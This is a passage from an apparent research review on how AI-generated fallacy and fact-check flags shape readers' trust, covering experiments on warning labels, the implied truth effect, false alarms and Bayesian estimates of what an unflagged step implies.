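Suppose the checker flags "400 patients" in step 2. The flag can come with a reason ("this number is wrong"), evidence ("the trial report gives 40") or a description of the tool ("this tool compares claims with published sources"). The evidence lets the manager check the flag immediately. The description would be the same beside every flag in the memo, including the false alarms, so it doesn't help the manager judge whether this flag is right.

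Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested that last kind of explanation in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* They showed 1,473 Americans 20 social media posts, half of them false, and asked how likely they were to share each one. One group saw no labels. For a second group, every false post had a label saying that a system combining AI with ratings from ordinary people had judged it false. A third group saw the same label with a fixed description of how the system worked.

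Both kinds of label widened the gap between people's willingness to share true posts and false ones. The description seemed to widen it a little further, but the evidence was inconclusive. With the description, people found the labels somewhat more informative but did not report trusting them more. Because the imaginary system never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether a description helps people notice wrong flags.

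Epstein and colleagues review mixed evidence on how much to explain. A meta-analysis found that detailed corrections of misinformation work better than brief ones, but a later experiment found that the style of a correction made little difference. Other studies found that even nonsensical explanations can make people more willing to accept a computer's advice. A reason beside a flag may therefore make readers more likely to accept the flag without helping them judge whether it is right. To rule this out, an experiment would have to put equally fluent reasons beside right and wrong flags, then check whether readers rejected only the faulty steps.

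The experiment with Theta gives some support for showing evidence. Participants correctly rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened the sources, compared with 24.2% when they left available sources closed. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. More importantly, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Quoting the trial report's figure inside the flag would probably reach more readers than linking to the report, although Kim and colleagues did not compare the two.

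Where a flag appears also matters. Epstein and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, labels on particular false headlines lowered belief in them more than a general warning about misinformation did. The general warning also made people doubt true headlines. This favours a flag on step 3 over a banner at the top of the memo. But a headline is a single claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether to put the flag beside the faulty inference, the recommendation that depends on it, or both.

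### Who issues the flag

People might take a flag more or less seriously because a machine issued it. Horne (2024) tested this in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, recruiting 2,215 American users of Facebook and Twitter in May 2023 and analysing the answers of the 2,049 who finished the survey. Each participant saw four true posts and four false ones. Depending on the group, the false posts carried either no label or a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform.

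All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, trust fell by 0.14 with a warning from AI, 0.12 with one from fact-checkers, 0.11 with one from other users and 0.10 with one from the platform. None of the differences between the four sources was statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

The source of the warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. In that group, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts significantly more than any other warning, and the platform's warning had no significant effect. Among people who trusted news organisations more, the AI warning worked no better than the others. Horne also cites a study of willingness to share posts, in which fact-checkers' warnings worked best and the AI's worst, so the ranking of sources is not settled.

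The verdicts in Horne's experiment came from professional fact-checkers, even when the label named another source, and only false posts carried warnings. The results therefore show how people respond to the source named on a flag, not how well they cope with a checker that makes mistakes. A source that readers trust more would also make false alarms more persuasive. Opinions of AI may also have changed since 2023.

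Readers may also forget which claims were flagged. About 90% of participants in the labelled groups knew that they had seen warnings, but on average they correctly identified only 60% of the headlines that had carried one, even though they had read just eight short posts. A manager who reads a long report in the morning and makes the decision in the afternoon might remember that the report contained problems but not which figures to avoid.

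### Judgement without the aid

Even if flags help while they are on the page, readers may come to depend on them. The best available evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks. The study used a chatbot rather than flags, and the material was news photographs with captions, some real and some AI-generated.

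Participants attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each one they:

1. judged four items as real or fake on their own;
2. discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of wrong judgements, and then judged them again;
3. judged new items without help.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When participants had started with a wrong judgement, they changed it in 81% of conversations. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers had first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants could do well simply by agreeing with it.

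Participants judged the new items alone, straight after using the chatbot, and were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from accepting more fake items as real. They recognised real items about as well as before.

Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness at the end of the session may explain part of this. Judgements at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because participants made them after a two-week break and before any help that day. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people learned little from the chatbot than that it damaged their abilities.

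Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so even the larger decline is hard to interpret. People who judged similar items for a month without help might also have become bored and careless. Another 38 people dropped out or failed attention checks, and they might have shown a different pattern.

How the chatbot helped may also matter. People whose conversations included more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they received any help (a correlation of 0.46), while people tended to be worse when the chatbot gave away the answer at the start (−0.31). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that questions may teach better than answers. But the chatbot responded to what each person had said, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had different conversations. The researchers also examined many strategies, which makes some chance correlations likely.

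A flag worded as a question, such as "Is she qualified in cardiology?", leaves the manager to assess part of the argument, whereas "Fallacy: appeal to authority" provides a verdict. The question might therefore prepare the manager better for a memo that has no flags. A fair test would randomly assign readers to see questions, verdicts or no flags for several weeks, then give all of them unflagged memos containing both sound and faulty arguments.

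## Why unflagged content gains credibility

If a checker flags the wrong patient count in step 2 of the hospital memo and leaves step 3 alone, the manager may conclude that the software also checked the 90% figure in step 3 and found no error. This is the implied truth effect, in which people believe unflagged items more because other items carry warnings. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, attributes the effect to users assuming that unlabelled content has passed a fact check.

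The experiments on this effect used news headlines and social media images, not AI-written arguments, so applying them to the memo takes some guesswork.

### Two experiments on headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, named the effect and tested it in two online experiments with Americans. In the first, run in July and August 2017, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. In the other group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

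On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines got an average rating of 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw warnings on some false headlines, they averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. True headlines, which never carried a warning, averaged 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the warning group. The increase for headlines without a warning, called the implied truth effect, was small, about a third the size of the warning effect. It was statistically significant and did not clearly differ between true and false headlines.

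The researchers also asked some people in the warning group what they thought a missing warning meant. Of these, 21.5% believed that fact-checkers had verified the headline, and about half said that nobody had checked it yet.

The second experiment, in February 2019, had 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content on social media. They saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each. This time the warning was a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The instructions explained what the stamps meant and said the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

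| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | not applicable | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | not applicable | not applicable | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When stamps appeared on only some of the false headlines, people became more willing to share the unstamped false ones. Across true and false headlines, having no stamp increased sharing about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third group.

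Verification tags slightly reversed the effect, making people less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was. The proportion of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%. Pennycook and colleagues had predicted that the effect would disappear, not reverse. They suggest that people also consider things other than accuracy when they share, such as the embarrassment of passing on something false.

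### What a missing flag is worth

Pennycook and colleagues show with a Bayesian model that a rational reader, too, would believe an unflagged item more. The same reasoning applies to a checker with a known recall and false-positive rate.

Let p be the probability that a step is sound before any checking, c the chance that the checker examined it, r the checker's recall and f its false-positive rate. A sound step goes unflagged if the checker did not examine it, which has probability 1 − c, or examined it without raising a false alarm, which has probability c(1 − f). Together these come to 1 − cf. In the same way, a faulty step goes unflagged with probability 1 − cr. By Bayes' rule,

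belief after no flag = p(1 − cf) / [p(1 − cf) + (1 − p)(1 − cr)].

This is higher than p whenever c > 0 and r > f, because faulty steps are then less likely than sound ones to go unflagged.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which 90% of steps are sound. The false-positive rate of 16.6% comes from Singh and colleagues, who measured it in 2026 for a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier on ordinary comments. The recall and coverage values are invented.

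| Checker | Chance that an unflagged step is sound | Remaining risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Examines every step, recall 80% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Examines half the steps, recall 80% | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Examines every step, recall 20% | 90.4% | 9.6% |

The last row could describe subtle errors, which a checker may miss far more often than obvious ones. Suppose the manager knows that the checker catches 80% of errors overall, and so becomes 7.4 points more confident in step 3, reaching 97.4%. If the checker catches only 20% of the kind of error step 3 might contain, just 0.4 points of that rise are justified. The chance that step 3 is wrong is then nearly four times what the manager thinks it is.

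A missing flag can even be a reason for more doubt. The same classifier flagged 58.9% of sound arguments that used a fallacy's scheme. If 90% of arguments using such a scheme were sound, and the classifier caught only 20% of the subtly fallacious ones, 82% of the unflagged arguments would be sound.

### Whether the extra belief was excessive

In the first headline experiment, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning (67%) were true. In the second, when only false headlines had stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true. In both control groups, the share was 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the news would therefore have been right to trust the unflagged headlines more.

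Even the belief that unstamped headlines had been verified was often right. If Snopes had checked 75% of the true headlines, as the instructions implied, 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines had passed a check. It would be a mistake to assume that all 20 had, since four were false.

The stamps also did more good than harm overall in that experiment. People's willingness to share false headlines, stamped and unstamped combined, fell from 29.8% to about 21%, while their willingness to share true headlines rose by 3.6 points.

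Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase the spread of false news if fewer than a third of false headlines carried one. In their second experiment, warnings reduced sharing of flagged false headlines by 13.7 points and increased sharing of unflagged ones by 6.4 points. If there are two unflagged false headlines for every flagged one, the increases total 12.8 points and roughly cancel the reduction.

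This estimate assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when warnings become rarer. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may shrink if people believe most headlines go unchecked. The formula also shows it shrinking, since the rise in belief approaches zero as c does.

A reader who knows a checker's coverage and error rates and follows Bayes' rule will not, on average, believe faulty steps more after seeing its flags. In the table's third row, the checker flags 40% of the faulty steps, and the reader's belief in those falls from 90% to 65%. Belief in the other 60% rises to 93%, so average belief in a faulty step falls to 82%. Flags can increase false belief overall only if readers draw the wrong conclusion from them, for instance by overestimating how much the checker examines or catches.

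### Later tests and reviews

*Real Solutions for Fake News* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a May 2017 experiment that found no significant implied truth effect. The 2,561 participants rated nine headlines, and about half of the participants first read a general warning about false news. About two-thirds saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of the six false headlines, and the other participants saw no tags.

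Clayton and colleagues found that untagged false headlines gained 0.02 points on a four-point scale when others carried "Disputed" tags and 0.04 when others carried "Rated false" tags. This is compatible with the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which found a rise equivalent to about 0.03 points on that scale. However, each person in Clayton and colleagues' tagged groups saw only two untagged false headlines, and the uncertainty range for "Rated false" runs from about −0.04 to 0.12. The result is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

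*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested images instead of headlines. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each image had happened.

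Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011), where greater belief would be harmful. The difference between these two rises was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to determine which images drive the effect. The study is therefore evidence that labels slightly raise belief in unlabelled images overall, but it does not establish that they make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

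An experiment with AI labels on headlines gives only indirect evidence. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated scored 0.18 points lower than unlabelled ones in a control group, and 0.20 points lower than unlabelled ones in a group where all labels were correct. Correct labels on other headlines therefore raised the scores of unlabelled ones by only about 0.02 points, far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

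Reviews of warning labels mostly examine how labels affect the posts that carry them. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) concludes that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, by an amount that depends on the design of the label and the content. This supports the warning effect, but a label that works well on one post can still make unlabeled posts more believable.

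*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. The experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts, so few were left to gain credibility from an implied truth effect. A checker that misses most subtle errors leaves many unflagged errors that could gain credibility this way.

Rand, who also worked on the 2020 study, told MIT News that "we robustly observe this implied-truth effect". That fairly describes the team's own two experiments. Those experiments and the later work make a small effect likely, but its size for any particular kind of flag is uncertain.

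### From headlines to steps in an argument

The most direct sign that fallacy flags could make unflagged text seem more credible is a comment from one of the 18 people who tried Iffy-Or-Not, a browser extension that highlights fallacies. This participant worried that readers might think "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate". Another noticed unsubstantiated statements that the extension had not highlighted. Lim and colleagues recognise the risk but did not measure it. In a related test, Highlighted Chain of Thought, which highlights supporting facts rather than errors, made students accept more wrong answers.

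Flags on reasoning could have a larger effect than warnings on headlines. Readers know that fact-checkers cannot check every news story, but they may assume that software has checked all of a four-step memo. If they do, c is close to 1 and the formula gives a larger rise in belief.

That assumption can be wrong even when the software has read every word. A fact checker that flags "400 patients" may not test inferences, such as the one in step 3. If it doesn't, the lack of a flag there should not change how much the manager trusts that step. Pennycook and colleagues raise a similar concern about news, that warnings on plainly fabricated stories could make misleading accounts of real events seem more accurate.

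A correct flag could increase misplaced trust in the unflagged steps. Once the manager has confirmed that the trial had 40 patients, the checker looks competent, and the lack of a flag on step 3 looks more reassuring. But a checker's success at finding a wrong number is weak evidence that it can find a bad inference. If it shares the weaknesses of the model that wrote the reasoning, it may miss the errors that model tends to make.

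A flag on one step could also make readers trust the unflagged steps less. The steps of a memo come from one writer, unlike headlines, which come from many sources, so an error in one step is evidence that others may be wrong too.

Suppose half of all AI memos are careful, with 5% of their steps wrong, and half are careless, with 25% wrong. A randomly chosen step is then 85% likely to be sound. If the manager confirms an error in one step, the chance that the memo is careless rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that another of its steps is sound falls from 85% to 78%. The table adjusts the 78% figure for whether that step is flagged, assuming that the checker examines every step and has a false-positive rate of 16.6%.

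| What the manager knows about a step | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the average for AI memos | 85% | 85% |
| It has no flag | 96% | 86% |
| It has no flag, but another step is wrong | 94% | 79% |

With the better checker, the manager should trust the unflagged step more than before, though less than if the other step had been sound. With the weaker checker, the manager should trust it less than before. A reader who responds only to the missing flag would be overconfident in both cases, but much more so with the weaker checker.

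Steps also depend on each other, unlike separate headlines. If a checker flags the conclusion in step 3 but not the recommendation in step 4, the manager should still reconsider step 4, because it partly relies on step 3. A manager who treats every unflagged step as approved would accept the recommendation without reconsidering it.

An argument without flags can also look much safer than it is because small risks add up across its steps. If each unflagged step is 97.4% likely to be sound and errors are independent, an argument that needs ten such steps has a 77% chance of containing no error. At a recall of 20%, that chance falls to 36%, barely above the 35% for ten unchecked steps.

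Several predictions about AI reasoning remain untested:

- Readers believe a faulty step more when the checker has flagged another step in the same argument.
- The rise is larger when readers think that the checker examined the whole text.
- A confirmed error lowers belief in unflagged steps by the same writer, and this can outweigh the implied truth effect.
- Readers lower their belief in an unflagged conclusion when one of its premises has a flag.

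An experiment could test the first prediction with memos that each contain two faulty steps. Researchers would randomly flag one of them, both or neither, then compare how often readers accept a faulty step when only the other is flagged with how often they accept it when neither is. Including some sound steps would show whether any rise in belief is limited to errors or applies to everything unflagged. To test the second prediction, the researchers could vary what they tell readers about the checker's coverage.

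### Verification tags

In the second headline experiment, verification tags removed the implied truth effect because they made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. In the formula, belief in an unmarked item should stay at p if every checked item carries a warning or verification tag and true and false items are equally likely to be checked.

But the tags also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no tag. Similarly, a sound recommendation in the memo might look weak beside verified facts because no source can confirm it.

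A tag from an unreliable checker is also much weaker evidence than one from a professional fact-checker. Suppose the software puts a "checked" tick on every step it examined and did not flag. If it catches 80% of errors, a ticked step is 97.4% likely to be sound. If it catches only 20%, the likelihood is 90.4%, hardly better than the 90% for a step nobody has checked. The tick accurately records what the software did, but a reader who takes it to mean "correct" will be too confident.

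A useful verification tag needs a stricter test than the absence of a flag. For the patient count, the checker could require a passage in the trial report that gives the same number for the same group. In a hypothetical case where 60% of sound steps and 5% of faulty ones passed this test, a tagged step would be 99% likely to be sound. The certification system that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested works on this principle, and most of the numbers it certified were properly supported.

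Steps that fail the stricter test should then lose some credibility. In the same example, the chance that a step without the tag is sound would fall from 90% to 79%. The step would still probably be sound, so it would be accurate to describe it as "not verified" rather than "probably wrong".

### Marks for unchecked text

If unchecked claims were marked "not checked", the manager would know not to read anything into their lack of an error flag. This mark differs from "not verified", which means the checker looked for support and found none. Google's double-check feature highlights neither unevaluated claims nor non-factual statements, and a grey mark on the unevaluated claims would distinguish the two.

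A general notice at the top of the memo may not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that the implied truth effect persists even when participants are told about the labelling policy. In the second headline experiment, the instructions said that unchecked headlines would have no stamp, but people still became more willing to share unstamped ones. Marks beside individual steps might work better because readers would see them while judging each step, but the experiment did not test this.

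The notice should also name the kind of check. "Numbers checked against the trial report; reasoning not checked" would help the manager with step 3, while "fact-checked" could suggest that the reasoning had been checked too. In a long report, one such line per section might be a reasonable compromise between clarity and clutter.

Unchecked text is a particular problem while a check is still running. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers disputed it. An AI checker may need only minutes, but a manager can read a four-step memo faster than that. A "still checking" mark would keep the manager from mistaking an unfinished check for a clean result.

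### Published miss rates

Developers could also publish how many errors their checker misses, with a separate rate for each type of error. A checker might find 8 in 10 wrong numbers but only 2 in 10 wrong inferences. The manager needs the rate for errors like the one in step 3, so an average of the two would not help much.

The chance that an unflagged step is wrong depends partly on how common errors are, so even a correct miss rate does not give it directly. In the invented 100-step example at the start, the checker missed 4 of 20 errors, a miss rate of 20%. Those 4 errors were among 76 unflagged steps, so each unflagged step had about a 5% chance of being wrong. Publishing this second figure would save readers a calculation, but it applies only to text with a similar share of errors.

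To measure either figure, people have to search unflagged text for errors, which takes a lot of work, and they can still miss subtle ones. A miss rate based only on errors that an earlier checker found will probably be too low.

There is little evidence on how readers would use these numbers. Lim and colleagues asked their 18 participants about the accuracy figure they had seen for Iffy-Or-Not. Thirteen expressed some scepticism about the extension, four were not particularly concerned about accuracy, and one said the figure increased their trust. These were interview answers without a comparison group, and the figure covered accuracy, not misses. It is still unknown whether a published miss rate makes people examine unflagged text more carefully.

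Lim and colleagues propose instead that their extension hide its highlights behind a small chart at the end of the text, so that people read the whole argument before seeing any flags. The manager would then have to judge step 3 without knowing whether the checker had flagged it. The researchers have not tested this design, and they warn that people can be slow to abandon a belief once formed, so late flags might correct fewer errors.

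## What wrong flags do to trust

Suppose the checker wrongly flags the cardiologist's recommendation in step 1 of the hospital memo as an appeal to authority. A manager who believes the flag dismisses a good reason. One who notices the mistake may ignore the next flag, even if that is the correct one on step 3. One who can't tell whether the flag is right may start to doubt the whole memo, or the checker.

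A wrong flag can lead readers to reject a sound step or ignore later flags, but these effects tend to occur in different readers. Readers who don't notice the mistake reject the step and keep trusting the checker, while those who notice it still accept the step but trust the checker less. The experiments below used headlines, news articles, images and alarms instead of AI-written arguments.

### Sound items that readers disbelieve

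*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of a real AI system's wrong verdicts. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each half, one group saw only the headlines, another saw ChatGPT's assessment below every headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

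The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each claim was likely to be true. They sorted its written answers into three verdicts.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Treated as an error flag, the "false" verdict had a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 20% and a precision of 82%, but it didn't improve people's discernment. People who saw every assessment scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than the control group, with an uncertainty range from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. People who could choose whether to look had about the same discernment as the control group.

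The results for each verdict suggest why. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. But DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that it correctly called false. If those correct verdicts had lowered belief as much as the wrong ones did, the net effect of all the "false" verdicts would have been to raise discernment by about 9 points (0.90 × 12.75 − 0.20 × 12.75).

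The human fact checks barely changed belief in false headlines either, so the headlines may partly explain that result. Those checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. The comparison doesn't show that people prefer checks written by humans, because every human check was correct and opened with a plain verdict, while ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. The researchers also collected the human-check data a year after the rest.

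An "unsure" verdict from ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise for true headlines with the same verdict. This suggests readers weren't simply inferring that an "unsure" headline was probably true, which would have been reasonable. ChatGPT called most false headlines false, so 13 of the 15 it was unsure about were true. But that inference should have raised belief in the true headlines too. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that "unverified" beside a false claim will make readers more cautious.

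The analysis by verdict was exploratory, and one of its two main effects rests on four headlines and the other on two, so other headlines could give quite different figures. The checker is also out of date. The researchers collected its assessments and readers' responses to them in early 2023, and many current checkers search for evidence before giving a verdict, so the counts in the table are a poor guide to today's error rates. The more lasting result is that readers believed true statements less when an AI system wrongly called them false, although opinions of AI may also have changed since then.

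Making the assessments optional did not solve the problem. Participants who opened an assessment that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left it closed. The assessment probably didn't cause this. People may have opened it mainly for headlines they already believed, then kept their opinion. If readers have to click to see the explanation for a fallacy flag, those who click may likewise be the least willing to accept it.

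### False labels and tainted truth

Someone can also attach a wrong label on purpose. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) studied the effects of labeling an authentic political speech as misinformation or a deepfake. They surveyed people in two waves, with 788 taking part in the second, to look for longer-term effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarizes their findings as showing that such labels can make authentic content less credible. In the hospital memo example, a rival manufacturer could circulate a correct trial result labeled "fact-checked: false".

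A wrong warning can also discredit accurate information that it doesn't mention. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. The article was vague, accurate, or accurate except for 11 altered facts. Half the participants then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

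When asked about facts that the article had reported correctly, people chose the right answer 72 to 76% of the time without the warning and 68 to 70% of the time with it. Only one of the three comparisons behind those ranges was statistically significant, a fall of 8.4 points among people who had read the fully accurate article. Even with the warning, those readers did better than people who had read the vague article, who scored 59%, so the false warning removed only part of the accurate article's benefit.

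When the article did contain altered facts, the same warning reduced the share of questions on which people chose the false detail from 33% to 25%. But readers found the article less credible after a warning whether or not it contained any errors. They couldn't tell which facts the warning referred to, so they discounted the source.

A "this memo contains errors" banner would have the same fault, as did the general warning about false news that Clayton and colleagues tested on headlines. Flags on individual facts may do less of this damage, but the experiment did not test them.

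### Ignored alarms

Readers who recognise false alarms may stop paying attention to flags. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about this "cry wolf" effect in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. The effect is one reason OpenAI designed its code reviewer to favour precision.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. A manager who reconsiders step 3 because it has a flag is complying, and one who skims step 2 because it has no flag is relying on the checker.

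Compliance should depend on the flags' precision, and reliance should depend on the chance that an unflagged item is sound. False alarms would then mainly lower compliance, and misses would mainly lower reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the reading left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the reading went out of range in half of them.

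A quarter of the students had no aid. The rest had one that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One group's aid was always right, while the other two groups' aids were right on only 60% of trials. One of these two aids caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

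| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | not applicable | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Agreement with correct alarms | not applicable | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Response time on trials with a correct alarm | 0.91 s* | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

*Response time on the corresponding trials without an alarm.

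Students whose aid raised false alarms had a significantly lower d′, meaning worse detection, than students with no aid, but students whose aid missed failures did not. False alarms were therefore worse than misses for the task the aid was meant to support.

The students still accepted 93% of the correct alarms, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they distrusted the alarms enough to check the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

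False alarms lowered reliance too. The students whose aid gave false alarms had no reason to watch the gauge between alarms, because the aid never missed a failure. Yet their tracking during silent periods was significantly worse than that of students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were looking at the gauge anyway. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures, but that difference was not statistically significant.

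Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People notice false alarms more easily than misses, so they may conclude that the aid is unreliable in general and stop distinguishing between its two kinds of error. The aid that gave false alarms also issued alerts far more often than the others, and the interruptions alone could have disrupted the tracking.

An experiment with simulated drone flights offers some support (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Pilots flew with no aid, a perfect aid, or a 60% reliable aid prone to either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small for firm conclusions about independence. Another experiment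 found a more even pattern, in which false alarms disrupted compliance more than reliance and misses did the reverse.

### From alarms to arguments

These results probably apply best to checkers whose mistakes are easy to see, such as one that flags a correctly copied number. The students saw the right answer at the end of every trial, when the screen turned green or red, but a manager who rejects the flag on the cardiologist may never learn whether the flag was wrong. False fallacy flags could therefore cause less distrust than false alarms on a gauge, but lead people to discard more sound arguments.

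The students' time pressure also matters. They had to respond to each alarm within seconds while doing another task, but a reader can come back to a flag later. A manager with an hour to read four steps can check every flag, so a few false alarms may do little harm. Someone reviewing 50 reports before lunch is closer to the students' position, but may lack the expertise to check a fallacy flag, whereas the students could check any alarm by reading the gauge. A busy reader might then ignore the flag instead of taking longer over it.

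Relying less on the checker's silence could be useful. In the alarm experiment it had no benefit, because the aid was always right when it was silent. But unflagged steps in an AI memo can be wrong, and the implied truth effect tends to make readers trust them too much. A manager who has seen the checker wrongly flag step 1 may read the unflagged steps more carefully and catch an error it missed. This would be a poor way to encourage careful reading, though, if the manager also stopped taking correct flags seriously.

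The experiment also did not measure how trust declines. The students, only about eight per group, knew from the start what kind of mistakes to expect. The experiment shows how people work with an aid they know is unreliable, which may differ from how they react when a trusted checker makes its first obvious mistake.

### Doubt that spreads to true information

Warnings can make people doubt true information even when the warnings are correct. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and Zhang, 2024) reports experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts that fact-checked a claim, taught media literacy or reported on misinformation. Each type came in its usual form and in a version designed to cause less general doubt. A control group saw none of these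 posts. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

In the United States and Poland, most of the posts lowered belief in false claims, but most also lowered belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were largely insignificant. The redesigned posts did not clearly do better than the usual ones, and trust in institutions such as journalism and science hardly changed.

Because most claims that people read are true, a small loss of belief in true claims can outweigh a larger loss of belief in false ones. In the United States, a fact check that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.352 points and ratings of true claims by 0.106. If each point counts equally, the total loss of belief is greater for true claims than for false ones when fewer than about 23% of claims are false (0.23 × 0.352 ≈ 0.77 × 0.106). If 10% of claims were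 false, it would be about 2.7 times as large for true claims.

The fact checks may still have done more good than harm. A slightly lower rating for a true claim may not change anyone's decision, and both kinds of fact check improved discernment in the United States. The effects there had disappeared a week later. Still, the comparison gives another reason to flag specific claims instead of warning about a whole memo.

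Hoes and colleagues report that fact checks emphasising the claim instead of the person who made it lowered American participants' belief in false claims by 0.374 points, with no significant rise in scepticism. The difference from the other fact check was not clear enough to recommend one over the other. The result is still a reason to try flags about the specific claim, such as "the trial report gives 40 patients", before flags about the AI, such as "this AI makes up numbers", which invite doubt about everything it wrote.

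### Mistakes that people do not notice

People expect wrong labels to damage trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports on five focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU, held between December 2024 and February 2025. Many said they would lose confidence in a system for labelling AI images if they saw it make mistakes. Some would accept an occasional error, while one participant wanted "zero error". A few would also trust a newspaper less if it repeatedly published images with wrong labels, even though the labelling system had made the mistakes.

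Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

The same researchers then tested how people use labels that are sometimes wrong. In April 2025, they showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts, combining true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, and another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three labels was wrong, with some human-made images labelled and some AI images left unlabelled. The study tests trust in labels of an image's origin rather than in error flags.

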